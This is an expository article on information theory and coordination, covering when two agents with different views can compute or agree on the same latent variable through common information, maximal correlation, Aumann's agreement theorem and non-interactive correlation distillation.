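# When two agents with different observations can agree on the same latent variable

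## What does it mean for two agents to share a latent variable?

A latent variable, or latent for short, is a quantity in an agent's model that the agent does not observe directly and uses to explain or predict what it does observe. For example, a doctor who sees a rash and a fever may conclude that the patient has measles, which is the latent here. A second doctor who has only a blood sample may reach the same conclusion without communicating with the first. The agents need not be people, as long as each one receives data and computes something from it. Information theorists, statisticians and machine-learning researchers have all studied when such agreement has to happen and when it cannot, mostly without reading each other's work.

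Even in simple cases, "shared" can mean two things: that both agents can compute the variable from their own observations, or that the variable explains why their observations are related. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) illustrates each meaning with an example. In the first, two camera systems watch a road junction, and each labels passing objects from its own list. System A has the label "car" where System B has "sedan" and "SUV". Each system can translate its label into the same coarser list (light vehicle, heavy vehicle, person), and the two translations always match. In the second, two microphones record one speaker, each with its own background noise. Neither recording determines the voice exactly, so there is nothing on which the two can match perfectly. But the voice accounts for all the dependence between the recordings,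 so someone who already knows the voice learns nothing about one recording from the other.

### Views, probabilities and bits

The first agent receives data X and the second receives data Y. We call X and Y the agents' views. Their joint distribution gives the probability of every pair of values they can take. The smallest interesting case is the noisy bit pair, in which each agent receives a fair bit, meaning a 0 or a 1 with probability one half each, and the two bits are equal with probability 0.95. The joint distribution of this pair has four entries.

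| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.475 | 0.025 |
| X = 1 | 0.025 | 0.475 |

It is as if the second agent heard the first agent's coin flips over a bad telephone line that reverses one result in twenty. Karakasis and Saad consider the general case, with any error rate below one half, under its textbook name, the doubly symmetric binary source. If the bits X and Y are written as +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, the average of XY is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, which is their correlation.

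Two variables are independent when every joint probability is the product of the separate probabilities, so learning one doesn't change the odds for the other. For example, two unconnected flips of a fair coin are independent, and all four entries in their table equal 0.25. The two bits in the noisy pair are not independent.

Two variables are conditionally independent if they are independent once a third variable is known. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) uses the example of rolling a die that may be loaded. A six on the first roll makes a six on the second a little more likely, because it is evidence that the die is loaded. For someone who already knows how the die is loaded, the first roll does not help predict the second. Formally, X and Y are independent given W when P(x, y | w) = P(x | w) · P(y | w) for all values x, y and w. W is then called a mediator between X and Y.

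The remaining definitions measure uncertainty. The entropy of a variable, written H(X), is the average of log₂(1/p) over its possible values, where p is the probability of each value. Its unit is also called the bit, and an agent gains one such bit each time it rules out half of the remaining probability. *A visual introduction to information theory* (Pinkard and Waller, 2022) uses the example of drawing a marble from an urn. If four colours are equally likely, the colour of the marble has an entropy of 2 bits. If their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy drops to 1.75 bits because the colour is easier to guess. A fair bit has an entropy of 1. A constant has an entropy of 0, which matters here because two agents can always "agree" by ignoring their data and both giving the same constant answer, such as 7.

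Conditional entropy, H(Y | X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory* (Witten, 2018) uses the example of a noisy telephone, where H(Y | X) is what Bob still does not know about Alice's message, Y, after hearing a garbled version, X. Mutual information, I(X;Y), is the part he does learn, so I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X). It is symmetric in X and Y, and it is zero exactly when they are independent. In Pinkard and Waller's example of a black-and-white photograph of a coloured object, mutual information is how much the visible shape reveals, on average, about the missing colour.

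For the noisy bit pair the calculation is short. Y alone is a fair bit, so H(Y) = 1. An agent that knows X still faces a 5 per cent chance that Y differs, and the entropy of a 95-to-5 coin is

h(0.05) = 0.05 · log₂(1/0.05) + 0.95 · log₂(1/0.95) ≈ 0.216 + 0.070 = 0.286 bits.

The mutual information is therefore 1 − h(0.05) ≈ 0.714 bits. We can also compute this from the table. Each matching pair is 1.9 times as likely as it would be if the bits were independent, and each mismatched pair is a tenth as likely. The logarithms of these ratios are log₂ 1.9 ≈ 0.926 and log₂ 0.1 ≈ −3.322. Their average, weighted by the probabilities of a match (0.95) and a mismatch (0.05), is again about 0.714 bits.

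The mutual information of 0.714 bits measures how well one agent's view predicts the other's. The agents do not have 0.714 bits in common, at least not in the sense that the camera systems have "light vehicle" in common. Mutual information alone does not establish whether both agents hold any common variable, of 0.714 bits or less.

### Latents, functions and new names

Whether a variable is latent depends on the agent. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's observable variables as those it has immediate access to when it makes a decision. All other variables are latent. The paper's example is Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. It was latent for all of them until Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in September 1846.

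Comparing two agents' latents requires a precise definition of when one variable can be worked out from another. A variable B is a function of a variable A if the value of A determines the value of B, or equivalently if H(B | A) = 0. System B's label determines whether an object is a light vehicle, so "light vehicle" is a function of that label. The label is not a function of "light vehicle", because a light vehicle may be a sedan or an SUV. Wentworth and Lorell use a looser definition throughout, in which B is approximately a function of A if H(B | A) is at most some small number of bits.

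If each of two variables is a function of the other, they are the same up to relabelling. For example, temperature in Celsius and temperature in Fahrenheit are the same variable with different labels for its values. A definition based only on probabilities cannot distinguish two such variables, and for most purposes it should not.

Two good models of the same data can contain different latents. Consider two models of the noisy bit pair. In the first, the latent is a hidden fair bit W, and X and Y are copies of W with independent error rates of about 2.6 per cent. (Karakasis and Saad give this construction, which goes back to the information theorist Aaron Wyner.) In the second, the latent is X itself, and Y is a copy of X with a 5 per cent error rate. In both models the views are independent given the latent. Both also reproduce the table exactly, so no amount of data on the two bits could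 show either model to be wrong. Yet neither W nor X is a function of the other, and knowing one leaves about 0.17 bits of uncertainty about the other.

### Two meanings of "without communicating"

The agents in these problems send each other no messages, but that condition comes in a mild form and a severe one.

In the mild form, the agents make a plan first. *Coin flipping from a cosmic source* (Mossel and O'Donnell, 2018) considers several parties who receive noisy copies of the same random string, for example from a satellite broadcast. They cannot communicate once the data arrive, but they "agree beforehand" on the function that each will apply to its copy. *On extracting common random bits from correlated sources* (Bogdanov and Mossel, 2010) studies a similar task for two parties, Alice and Bob, and most of information theory also assumes that the parties can plan in advance. For the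 noisy bit pair, the agents might plan to each output the bit they see, and their outputs would then match 95 per cent of the time.

In the severe form, the agents never agreed on a plan, and each chose its functions alone. Suppose each agent tosses a coin to decide whether to output its bit or the opposite. The probability of a match falls to 0.5 · 0.95 + 0.5 · 0.05 = 0.5, the same as for two agents with no data. The agents have lost only a naming convention, since each output still determines the bit behind it. More data could not restore the convention, because swapping 0 and 1 for both agents leaves every entry of the table unchanged.

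*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem in machine learning, where agents trained separately have to cooperate when they first meet. In its simplest case, two agents each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, they earn 1 for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers, they earn nothing. Agents who could plan ahead would agree on one of the nine. Agents who share no names for the levers cannot tell those nine apart, and if each picks one of them at random, they match one time in nine and earn about 0.11 on average. The 0.9 lever is the only one both can single out, so they should pull it. The options agents can settle on without a plan depend on which ones the structure of the problem sets apart.

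Coordination has recently become much easier in practice. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs to play Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game, with partners they had never met. On one layout, where partners need to form a convention during play, agents that had learned by playing with copies of themselves scored 145 with their own partner and −81 with a partner from a separate training run. Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 174 and 172, respectively. The models in separate runs didn't see one another's work, but they all read the same written description of the game and presumably had much the same background knowledge. These agents therefore had no plan but shared many names, which puts them somewhere between the mild form and the severe one. Chirra and colleagues note that human players of the card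 game Hanabi often do plan, by agreeing before the game on how to read one another's hints.

Agents with a plan can do anything that agents without one can, so a proof that a task is impossible with a plan also applies to agents without one. For example, *Communication for Generating Correlation*, a survey by Sudan, Tyagi and Watanabe (2019), includes the result that parties who don't communicate cannot agree exactly on even one random bit unless their data already contained a shared one. But a protocol that works for agents with a plan may not work for agents who formed their concepts separately.

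### Three kinds of guarantee

The strictest guarantee is that both agents always compute the same value, so that f(X) = g(Y) for some functions f and g, as with the coarse labels at the road junction. Constant functions qualify trivially, so the question is how much entropy the matching value can have. Information theorists call the most informative such value the common part.

A weaker guarantee requires f(X) = g(Y) only with some probability, such as 0.95. This definition must also rule out constant functions, so Mossel and O'Donnell require each output to be 0 and 1 equally often. The task is called non-interactive correlation distillation. A major practical motive in *On extracting common random bits from correlated sources on large alphabets* (2012) is to obtain a unique identification string from noisy readings of process variations, the small physical differences that manufacturing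 leaves between devices.

In Wentworth and Lorell's setup, Alice and Bob each have a model of the same two observables, X1 and X2. The models assign the same probabilities to everything observable, but their latents may differ. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob uses, provided that X1 and X2 are independent given Bob's latent. The two models of the noisy bit pair show that this can fail, and Wentworth and Lorell prove that the guarantee holds only for latents of a special kind, which they call natural. Even then, Bob's latent may contain much information that Alice's does not, and the two are the same up to relabelling only if each is a function of the other.

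In this set-up, Alice and Bob both model both observables. It is easily confused with the one in which each agent has a separate view. Wentworth's post *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* gives the two agents the same spreadsheet and has each build a model alone, with no plan. A commenter there objects that real agents almost never see the same data, and that agents with different data may lack the latents they would need to understand each other. This objection is fair but weaker than it seems, because the theorem requires the agents to reach the same probabilities, and two large samples from one source would be enough for that. The objection applies fully when the sources themselves differ.

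### People and AI systems

A person and an AI system face this problem because they learn about the same world from different data and with different abilities, and neither can inspect the other's concepts. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that sends its camera and LiDAR (laser ranging) feeds to a human operator. The drone's system and the operator receive the same data, and the shapes of the surrounding objects are latent for both. But the system can estimate those shapes far better because the operator can't interpret the laser readings. In other cases, the system also has data that the person lacks.

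Nobody fixed beforehand which of the system's internal quantities should stand for which human concept, so the severe form of silence is the closer fit. The fit is imperfect because a model that learns from human writing also learns human names. People are in a similar position with one another. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) starts from the puzzle of why people with no central coordinator so often end up with concepts they can mutually recognise. Where their experience overlaps, a one-line dictionary entry is enough to match a word in one language with a word in another, but explaining "horse" to people who have never seen one takes a description of its anatomy and behaviour, and comparisons with animals they know.

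## When can both agents compute exactly the same variable?

The manual of dit, a software library for information theory, presents this question as a game with one player for each view on its page *Gács-Körner Common Information*. All the players know the joint distribution, and they are then isolated from one another. In each round, each player sees the value of its own view and writes down a symbol. The symbols must match in every round, and the players try to maximize the entropy of the symbols.

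The highest entropy that two players can reach is the Gács–Körner common information of X and Y, and the matching symbol that reaches it is their common part. The common information is the largest value of H(f(X)) over all pairs of functions f and g for which f(X) = g(Y) with probability one. Gács and Körner introduced it in "Common information is far less than mutual information" (*Problems of Control and Information Theory*, 1973), whose title is also its main result.

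### Finding the common part

The agents can use a graph with one dot for each value of X and one for each value of Y. A line joins a value of X to a value of Y if the two can ever occur together, however rarely. The lines link the dots into groups called connected components, each with its own number. Each agent finds the dot for the value it sees and outputs the number of that dot's component. The outputs always match because the two observed values occurred together, so a line joins their dots.

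In Karakasis and Saad's road junction example, lines join System A's "car" only to System B's "sedan" and "SUV", so these three labels form the component "light vehicle". If half of the passing objects were light vehicles, a quarter heavy vehicles and a quarter people, the common part would have an entropy of 1.5 bits.

No other rule on which the agents always match has higher entropy than the component number. Suppose that f(X) = g(Y) always holds. Then f("car") must equal both g("sedan") and g("SUV"), so g gives the same output for both. The same argument applies along every line in the drawing, so f and g are constant across each component. Any output on which the agents always match is therefore a function of the component number. That function either renames the components or merges some of them, which lowers the entropy. The common part is thus unique up to relabelling, as *Distributions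 Attaining Secret Key at a Rate of the Conditional Mutual Information* (2015) also shows.

Claude Shannon argued in 1953 that any two variables have a largest piece of information in common, but he did not say how to find it. *An Information Theoretic Condition for Perfect Reconstruction* (Delsol, Rioul and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm that follows the links between values that can occur together, inspecting each cell of the joint probability table once. The algorithm is fast for two lists of labels but impractical for raw images from two cameras, because the table would be too large to write down.

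### One cell in a million

Salamatian, Cohen and Médard (2016), in *Maximum Entropy Functions*, use a table with two equally likely blocks.

| | Y = 1 | Y = 2 | Y = 3 | Y = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| X = 4 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The values 1 and 2 form one component and the values 3 and 4 form the other. Each component has probability one half, so the agents have exactly 1 bit in common.

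Now let X = 2 and Y = 3 occur together with probability one in a million, with the other probabilities reduced slightly to keep the total at 1. This adds a line that joins the two components into one. The agents can now always match only if they output a constant, so the common information is 0 bits.

The mutual information falls only from 1 bit to about 0.99998 bits. If both agents keep reporting the old blocks, they will disagree once in a million rounds. They still share a bit for almost any practical purpose, so a common information of zero is a poor guide to how well two agents can coordinate.

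It is also hard to show from data that the common information is not zero, because no finite number of observations can prove that a cell is empty. A thousand observations would miss the joining cell 99.9 per cent of the time. In the road junction example, the three-way list holds only if System B never labels as "SUV" something that System A labels as a heavy vehicle. If that ever happens, the light and heavy components merge.

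Salamatian and colleagues repair the definition by tolerating a little uncertainty. They look for the functions f and g that maximize H(f(X)) while keeping H(f(X) | g(Y)) within a chosen limit. A limit of zero gives back the original common part. In the table with the joining cell, the old blocks leave an uncertainty of about 0.00002 bits, so a limit of 0.0001 bits is enough to recover the lost bit. They apply this to data compression. Two separate senders transmit the common part only once, and a helper who sees both sources sends a correction on the rare occasions when the two versions differ. However, the answer now depends on the limit. The best functions are also hard to compute in general, so Salamatian and colleagues offer only an approximate method.

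### Common information and mutual information

Common information is never larger than mutual information, and the proof takes three lines. Write K for the common part.

I(X;Y) = I(X,K ; Y)
= I(K;Y) + I(X;Y | K)
= H(K) + I(X;Y | K)

The first line holds because K is a function of X, so combining K with X adds no information. The second line splits the information about Y in X and K together into the information in K and the information X adds once K is known. The third line holds because K is also a function of Y, so knowing Y leaves no uncertainty about K. The last term, I(X;Y | K), is the average mutual information between the views once K is known. It is never negative, so H(K) is at most I(X;Y). The term is zero, and common information equals mutual information, exactly when X and Y are independent given K.

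Equality therefore means that the common part is also a mediator. (*Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (Yu and Tan, 2022) proves that this is also the only case in which Wyner common information, the least information a mediator must carry, equals the mutual information.) The two-block table without the joining cell is an example. Once the block is known, its four cells are equally likely, so knowing one value doesn't help in guessing the other, and both measures equal 1 bit.

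Karakasis and Saad give two examples built from three independent fair bits, A, B and C. In the first, X is the pair (A, B) and Y is the pair (A, C), so the common part is A and both measures again equal 1 bit. In the second, X is 1 only if A and B are both 1, and Y is 1 only if A and C are both 1. Both views are 0 whenever A is 0, so they are related, with mutual information of about 0.07 bits. But all four combinations of X and Y can occur, so the drawing has a single component and the views have no common part, even though A influences both.

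### Maximal correlation

The maximal correlation of X and Y is the largest correlation between any nonconstant function of X and any nonconstant function of Y. It ranges from 0, when the views are independent, to 1. In 1975, Hans Witsenhausen proved that two views have a common part with positive entropy exactly when their maximal correlation is 1.

If the drawing has at least two components, let each agent output +1 for the first component and −1 for the rest. The outputs always match, so their correlation is 1. Conversely, suppose that f(X) and g(Y) have a correlation of 1, and shift and rescale both to have average 0 and average square 1. The average of (f(X) − g(Y))² is then 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, so f(X) and g(Y) are always equal, and they are not constant.

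This second argument needs a pair of functions whose correlation equals 1. With infinitely many values, the correlations might only approach 1 without reaching it. Witsenhausen's criterion therefore comes with conditions, and Karakasis and Saad state two, either of which is enough. The first is that at least one of the views takes finitely many values. The second is that the square of the ratio of the joint probability (or density) to the product of the separate ones has a finite average when X and Y are drawn independently.

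The noisy bit pair fails the criterion. If each bit is written as +1 or −1, any function of it has the form a + bX, and shifting or scaling a variable does not change the size of its correlation with another. Any non-constant function of one bit therefore has correlation 0.9 or −0.9 with any non-constant function of the other. The maximal correlation is 0.9, an instance of the general rule for such pairs in *Decidability of Non-Interactive Simulation of Joint Distributions* (2016). The drawing also shows that the pair fails, because all four cells of the table are positive and so there is only one component. The agents share 0.714 bits of mutual information, but their common part is 0 bits.

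Suppose two measurements jointly follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), like the readings of two slightly inaccurate thermometers in the same room. If their correlation is ρ, their maximal correlation is |ρ|, which is below 1 unless one reading determines the other exactly. Below 1, their common information is 0, even though their mutual information, −½ log₂(1 − ρ²), is about 4.5 bits at ρ = 0.999 and grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. Rounding the readings to whole degrees does not help, because when the temperature is close to a rounding boundary, the two readings will sometimes fall on opposite sides of it. Since so much ordinary data looks like this, *Lossy Common Information in a Learnable Gray-Wyner Network* (2026) trains networks on a version of common information that tolerates some loss.

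Maximal correlation is better than common information at detecting that two agents almost have a common part. In the two-block table with the joining cell, it is still at least 0.999998. *On Non-Interactive Simulation of Joint Distributions* (2015) proves that a small change to a table can never make maximal correlation drop abruptly. However, a small change can make it jump up. Suppose that once in a million rounds both agents in the noisy bit pair see a "2" instead of their bits. The maximal correlation is now 1, because both agents always know whether this has happened, but the common information is only about 0.00002 bits. A maximal correlation of 1 therefore shows that a common part exists but doesn't measure its size.

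Finding the whole common part this way requires more than the single most correlated pair of functions. *Separable Computation of Information Measures* (Xu and Zheng, 2025) decomposes the joint distribution into a series of paired functions. Each pair is uncorrelated with the earlier pairs, and its two functions are no more strongly correlated with each other than those in any earlier pair. The functions in the pairs with a correlation of exactly 1 together determine the common part.

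### More data does not help

The agents might hope to do better by using many observations and allowing a small chance of error. This works in most of information theory. Single bits sent over a noisy telephone line often arrive wrong, but a long message encoded with a suitable error-correcting code can arrive intact with near certainty.

Gács and Körner proved that using many draws and allowing a small chance of disagreement does not let the agents agree on more information per draw. In Yu and Tan's version of the theorem, the agents receive n independent draws of X and Y. Each agent can apply any function to its whole sequence, and the outputs may differ with some small probability. The rate is the entropy of the output per draw. As n grows and the permitted error then shrinks to zero, the best achievable rate is exactly the common information of a single draw. The agents can reach that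 rate by computing the common part of each draw separately. A million draws of the noisy bit pair contain about 714,000 bits of mutual information, but the best achievable rate is zero.

The main step of the proof is to show that maximal correlation does not grow with the number of draws. Dividing each entry in the table for the noisy bit pair by the square root of P(x) · P(y), which is one half here, gives entries of 0.95 and 0.05. Every table of numbers has a list of singular values, which measure how much it stretches vectors in different directions. For a table rescaled in this way, the largest is always 1 and the second largest is the maximal correlation. Here they are 1 and 0.9. The singular values for two independent draws are all the products of these values: 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.81. The second largest is still 0.9. For a million draws, each singular value is a product of a million factors,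 each either 1 or 0.9, so the second largest is again 0.9. *On Non-Interactive Simulation of Joint Distributions* gives this argument for any pair of views and credits the result to Witsenhausen.

Suppose each agent turns its million bits into a single fair bit, and the two outputs differ with probability ε. Written as +1 and −1, the outputs have a correlation of 1 − 2ε. This correlation cannot exceed 0.9, so ε is at least 0.05. The agents can achieve 0.05 by each reporting the first bit it saw. *On the Duality of Additivity and Tensorization* (2015) describes this use of maximal correlation as Witsenhausen's extension of the 1973 result.

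When there is no common part, the full theorem follows quickly from the one-bit case. If the agents almost always matched on an output that took several values with appreciable probability, they could sort those values into two groups and get a bit on which they almost always matched, which the correlation bound rules out. When there is a common part, Yu and Tan use a lemma by Csiszár and Narayan, which is based on a conditional version of maximal correlation. The lemma implies that any output on which the agents almost always match is almost a function of the common parts of the individual draws. Csirmaz (2023), in *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem*, instead uses inequalities between entropies to avoid the deep theorems about random processes that the original proof relied on.

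In this version, the permitted error has to shrink to zero. Otherwise, the agents could inflate the entropy of their outputs without agreeing on anything more. For example, the first agent could report its entire sequence if its first seven bits are all 0 and report 7 otherwise, while the second agent always reports 7. Their outputs would differ less than 1 per cent of the time, yet the first agent's output would have an entropy of almost 0.008 bits per draw. Gács and Körner's original version excludes this by requiring the outputs to be spread almost evenly over their possible values. With that rule, their limit holds for any fixed error probability below one.

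### More than two agents

With three or more agents, the common part is the most informative variable that each agent can compute from its own view. Karakasis and Saad report a result by Tyagi and co-authors that one can find it in steps, by taking the common part of the first two views, then the common part of that variable and the third view, and so on.

Adding an agent can never increase the common information, and it can remove all of it. Suppose A, B and C are independent fair bits, and the first agent sees A and B, the second sees B and C, and the third sees A and C. Each pair has exactly one bit in common, but all three have nothing in common, because the first two share only B and the third knows nothing about B. At the road junction, a third system that could only tell vehicles from people would reduce the common list from three entries to two. According to dit's manual, the common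 information of a group is at most the smallest mutual information between any two of its members. We should therefore expect very little exact agreement across a large group of agents with different sensors, even if many pairs within it agree on a lot.

### The meet and common knowledge

The connected components also appear in economics. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) considers two people who each have partial information about the state of the world. Each person's information sorts the possible states into groups, and the person knows only which group contains the true state. In the present setting, a state is a pair of values (x, y). The first agent groups pairs with the same x, and the second groups pairs with the same y. The meet is the finest grouping in which both agents always know which group contains the true state. Its groups are the connected components, and the common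 part is the name of the group that contains the true state.

Aumann uses the meet to define common knowledge. An event is common knowledge if both agents know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. In the drawing, each further "knows that" is another step along a line. Suppose that in the two-block table with its joining cell, the first agent sees X = 1. It knows that both values are in the first block. It also knows that the second agent knows this, since Y must be 1 or 2, and either value rules out X = 3 and X = 4. But the second agent can't rule out X = 2, and if X were 2, the first agent could not rule out Y = 3 and so would not know that both values are in the first block. The third step therefore fails, and the block is not common knowledge. An event is common knowledge only if it holds throughout the component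 that contains the true state. The noisy bit pair has only one component, so the agents never have common knowledge of anything about their bits, although each can guess the other's bit with 95 per cent confidence.

Aumann's theorem is about two people who start with the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before they receive any information. Each then updates the probability of some event. If the two updated probabilities are common knowledge, they must be equal. To see why, suppose it is common knowledge that the first person's probability is q₁ and the second person's is q₂. Then the first person's probability is q₁ in each of that person's groups within the component. The probability of the event in the whole component is an average of these, so it is also q₁. By the same reasoning it is q₂, so q₁ = q₂.

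Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. In Aumann's counterexample there are four equally likely states. The first person can tell only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and the second only whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or {4}. The event is that the state is 1 or 4, and the true state is 1. The first person's probability is 1/2 and the second's is 1/3, and each knows the other's number. They can still disagree because the second person thinks the state may be 3, in which case the first would not know whether the second's probability was 1/3 or 1. Brandenburger, Contreras-Tejada and colleagues (2023), in *Agreement and Disagreement in a Non-Classical World*, point out that people can still disagree after any finite number of levels of knowing what the other knows. In ordinary probability theory, the theorem also holds if, instead of strictly knowing each other's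 probabilities, the two people are only certain of them at every level, meaning that they assign them probability 1.

Aumann's theorem assumes that both people have the event in their models and gave it the same probability at the start, so it doesn't guarantee that rational agents will converge on the same concepts. Two agents whose latents differ don't meet that condition. Of the two models of the noisy bit pair described earlier, one has a hidden bit W behind both views and the other has no such variable, so only the first assigns a probability to "W = 1". Aumann notes that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree, which might be evidence against shared priors, although he doesn't consider it conclusive.

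Equal probabilities do not imply equal information either. In another of Aumann's examples, two people start with no idea how biased a coin is, and each sees some private tosses. Someone who has seen a single head and someone who has seen three heads and a tail both give the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads.

A lemma in Yu and Tan's monograph applies more directly to latents. It concerns a latent about which either view alone is as informative as both together. For example, suppose two doctors use different tests for measles, and neither would change their estimate after seeing the other's result. Then any two test results that can occur together must give the same probability of measles. That probability is therefore constant along every line in the drawing, and so across each component, which means both doctors could work it out from the common part alone. If their tests have only one component,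 as the noisy bit pair does, the condition can hold only when neither test provides any evidence about measles.

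## How often can two agents agree on one bit?

Agents whose views have no common part can match most of the time, but never with certainty. In the simplest version of non-interactive correlation distillation, two agents agree on a plan beforehand. Each then sees its side of n independent draws from a joint distribution and outputs one fair bit, trying to match the other's bit as often as possible.

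### Witsenhausen's two bounds

Two fair bits that match with probability m have a correlation of 2m − 1. This cannot exceed ρ, the maximal correlation of a single draw, however many draws the agents use. So for every n,

m ≤ (1 + ρ)/2.

For the noisy bit pair, this limit is 95 per cent. The agents reach it by each copying the bit at one agreed position in their strings.

Other sources do not always allow the agents to reach the bound. The functions with the highest correlation may take many values, and turning them into single bits loses some of that correlation. Witsenhausen, who proved the upper bound, also showed that the loss is limited. If ρ* is the highest correlation that two fair output bits can have, then, as Kamath, Kumar and Manurangsi (2026), in *When Majority Fails*, state the result,

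(2/π) arcsin ρ ≤ ρ* ≤ ρ.

The lower bound comes from an explicit strategy that uses a function f of one draw of X and a function g of one draw of Y, both shifted to have average 0, whose correlation is ρ. The first agent adds up f over all its draws, and the second adds up g. Each outputs +1 if its sum is positive and −1 otherwise. By the central limit theorem, the two sums, suitably scaled, approach a pair of Gaussian variables U and V with correlation ρ.

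U and V have the same sign with probability 1 − arccos(ρ)/π. To see why, note that V equals ρU + √(1 − ρ²) · Z, where Z is another Gaussian variable, independent of U. The point (U, Z) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The sign of U depends on which side of one line through the origin the point lies, and the sign of V depends on which side of a second line it lies, at an angle of arccos ρ to the first. The signs differ when the point falls in one of the two wedges of angle arccos ρ between the lines, which happens with probability arccos(ρ)/π. At ρ = 0.9 the angle is 25.8 degrees out of 180, so the signs differ 14.4 per cent of the time and match 85.6 per cent of the time. The correlation of the signs is 1 − 2 arccos(ρ)/π, which equals (2/π) arcsin ρ.

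If the views are Gaussian, no strategy does better than this one. Yu and Tan give a proof due to Mossel and Neeman. Two thermometers whose readings have a correlation of 0.9 can therefore match on a fair bit at most 85.6 per cent of the time, however many readings they take. They reach this limit if each reports whether its first reading is above average. The noisy bit pair with the same maximal correlation allows 95 per cent. Each of Witsenhausen's bounds is thus exact for some source, and maximal correlation alone determines the best possible rate of agreement only to within a range. This range is narrow when the correlation is high, running from 98.6 to 99.95 per cent at ρ = 0.999.

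No general formula gives the exact answer for sources in between, but *Noise Stability is computable and low dimensional* (2017) provides an algorithm. Given a joint distribution, a target correlation and a tolerance, the algorithm either finds functions that come within the tolerance of the target or establishes that none exist. The paper also gives an explicit upper bound on the number of draws the agents would need.

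In Witsenhausen's strategy for the noisy bit pair, each agent takes a majority vote, reporting whichever value appears more often in its string. The agents match 92.9 per cent of the time with three bits, 91.5 per cent with five and about 86 per cent with 101. As the strings get longer, the rate falls towards 85.6 per cent. Voting is worse than copying one bit because many votes are close enough for a few errors to change the result.

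Many latents are not fair bits. Measles, for example, is rare, and rare events are harder to match on. Suppose each agent may output 1 only once in 1,024 rounds on average. They could agree on ten coordinates and output 1 only when all ten are 1. When the first agent outputs 1, the second does so with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. If each agent outputs 1 with probability a, the small-set expansion theorem in Yu and Tan's monograph limits this conditional probability to a^((1−ρ)/(1+ρ)) for any strategy, which here is about 69 per cent. The agents would still match in almost every round, but only because both nearly always output 0.

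### Agents who have not named the coordinates

Copying works only if both agents have agreed which coordinate to copy. Suppose they have 101 coordinates and no plan, and each picks one at random. They pick the same one with probability 1/101, and otherwise their bits are unrelated. They match with probability

(1/101) · 0.95 + (100/101) · 0.5 ≈ 0.504.

Better data would hardly help, because even with no noise and identical strings, the agents would match only 50.5 per cent of the time. The obstacle is symmetry, as in Treutlein and colleagues' game with nine equally good levers. Reordering the coordinates in the same way for both agents leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so nothing in it distinguishes coordinate 7 from coordinate 8.

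A majority vote avoids this problem because it treats all coordinates alike. Two agents who arrive at it separately match about 86 per cent of the time, and always match if there is no noise. They need only share a sign convention for which value is 0 and which is 1. If one agent reversed the values, they would match only 14 per cent of the time.

Majority is also close to the best that such agents can do. The influence of a coordinate is the probability that flipping it changes the output. Kamath and colleagues cite a 2010 theorem by Mossel and co-authors which shows that when every coordinate has low influence, agents who use the same function can agree at most slightly more often than they would with majority. A rule that treats many coordinates alike either gives each of them little influence or, like parity (whether the number of 1s in the string is odd or even), is so sensitive that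 noise destroys the agreement. For long strings, the lack of names therefore lowers the maximum rate of agreement from 95 per cent to about 85.6 per cent.

The same obstacle arises in research on zero-shot coordination between separately trained agents. An agent that trains only with copies of itself can learn to copy coordinate 7, score 95 per cent in training and then fail with an agent trained separately. Other-Play, which Hengyuan Hu and co-authors introduced in 2020, still trains the agent with a copy of itself, but uses a random symmetry of the task to relabel what the copy sees and does. If the relabelling shuffles the coordinates, copying coordinate 7 scores about 50 per cent and taking the majority still scores 86, so training favours the majority rule.

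Other-Play does not remove every tie. An agent that reports the minority value also scores 86 per cent with a shuffled copy of itself, the same as one that reports the majority value. But these two agents match each other only 14 per cent of the time, and separate training runs might produce one of each. Treutlein and colleagues proved that such ties can make Other-Play fail. They added a tie-breaking rule and showed that the extended method is optimal in their formal version of the problem. They were not satisfied with this solution, because zero-shot coordination is supposed to work without arbitrary conventions such as a tie-breaking rule.

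### Missing bits instead of wrong ones

In the erasure version of the problem, the first agent sees a string of fair bits. The second sees each bit with probability p and a blank otherwise. The maximal correlation is √p.

The agents can both report one agreed bit of the string. The second agent sees that bit with probability p and guesses otherwise, so they match with probability (1 + p)/2. Alternatively, the first agent can report the majority of its string, and the second can report whichever majority is more likely given the bits it sees. For long strings, the probability of a match then approaches 1/2 + arcsin(√p)/π. Both strategies give 75 per cent at p = 1/2. At p = 0.04, reporting the agreed bit gives 52 per cent and reporting the majority gives 56.4 per cent, because the second agent usually doesn't see the agreed bit, but the few bits it does see still give some evidence about the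 majority.

O'Donnell and Wright proved in 2012 that copying is best when at least half of the bits survive. They conjectured that when fewer than half survive, majority is best for any odd number of bits. *Counterexample to majority optimality in NICD with erasures* (Ivanisvili and Xie, 2025) refutes this conjecture with an example that has five bits and p = 0.4. The language model GPT-5 Pro found the example when Ivanisvili and Xie asked it to look for counterexamples in a public list of open problems. The first agent takes the majority of three votes: its first bit, its second bit, and the majority of the remaining three. The agents then match 71.512 per cent of the time, compared with 71.452 per cent for the ordinary majority of five. Ivanisvili and Xie checked the calculation by hand. They also proved that for any fixed odd number of bits, majority is best when p is close enough to 0.

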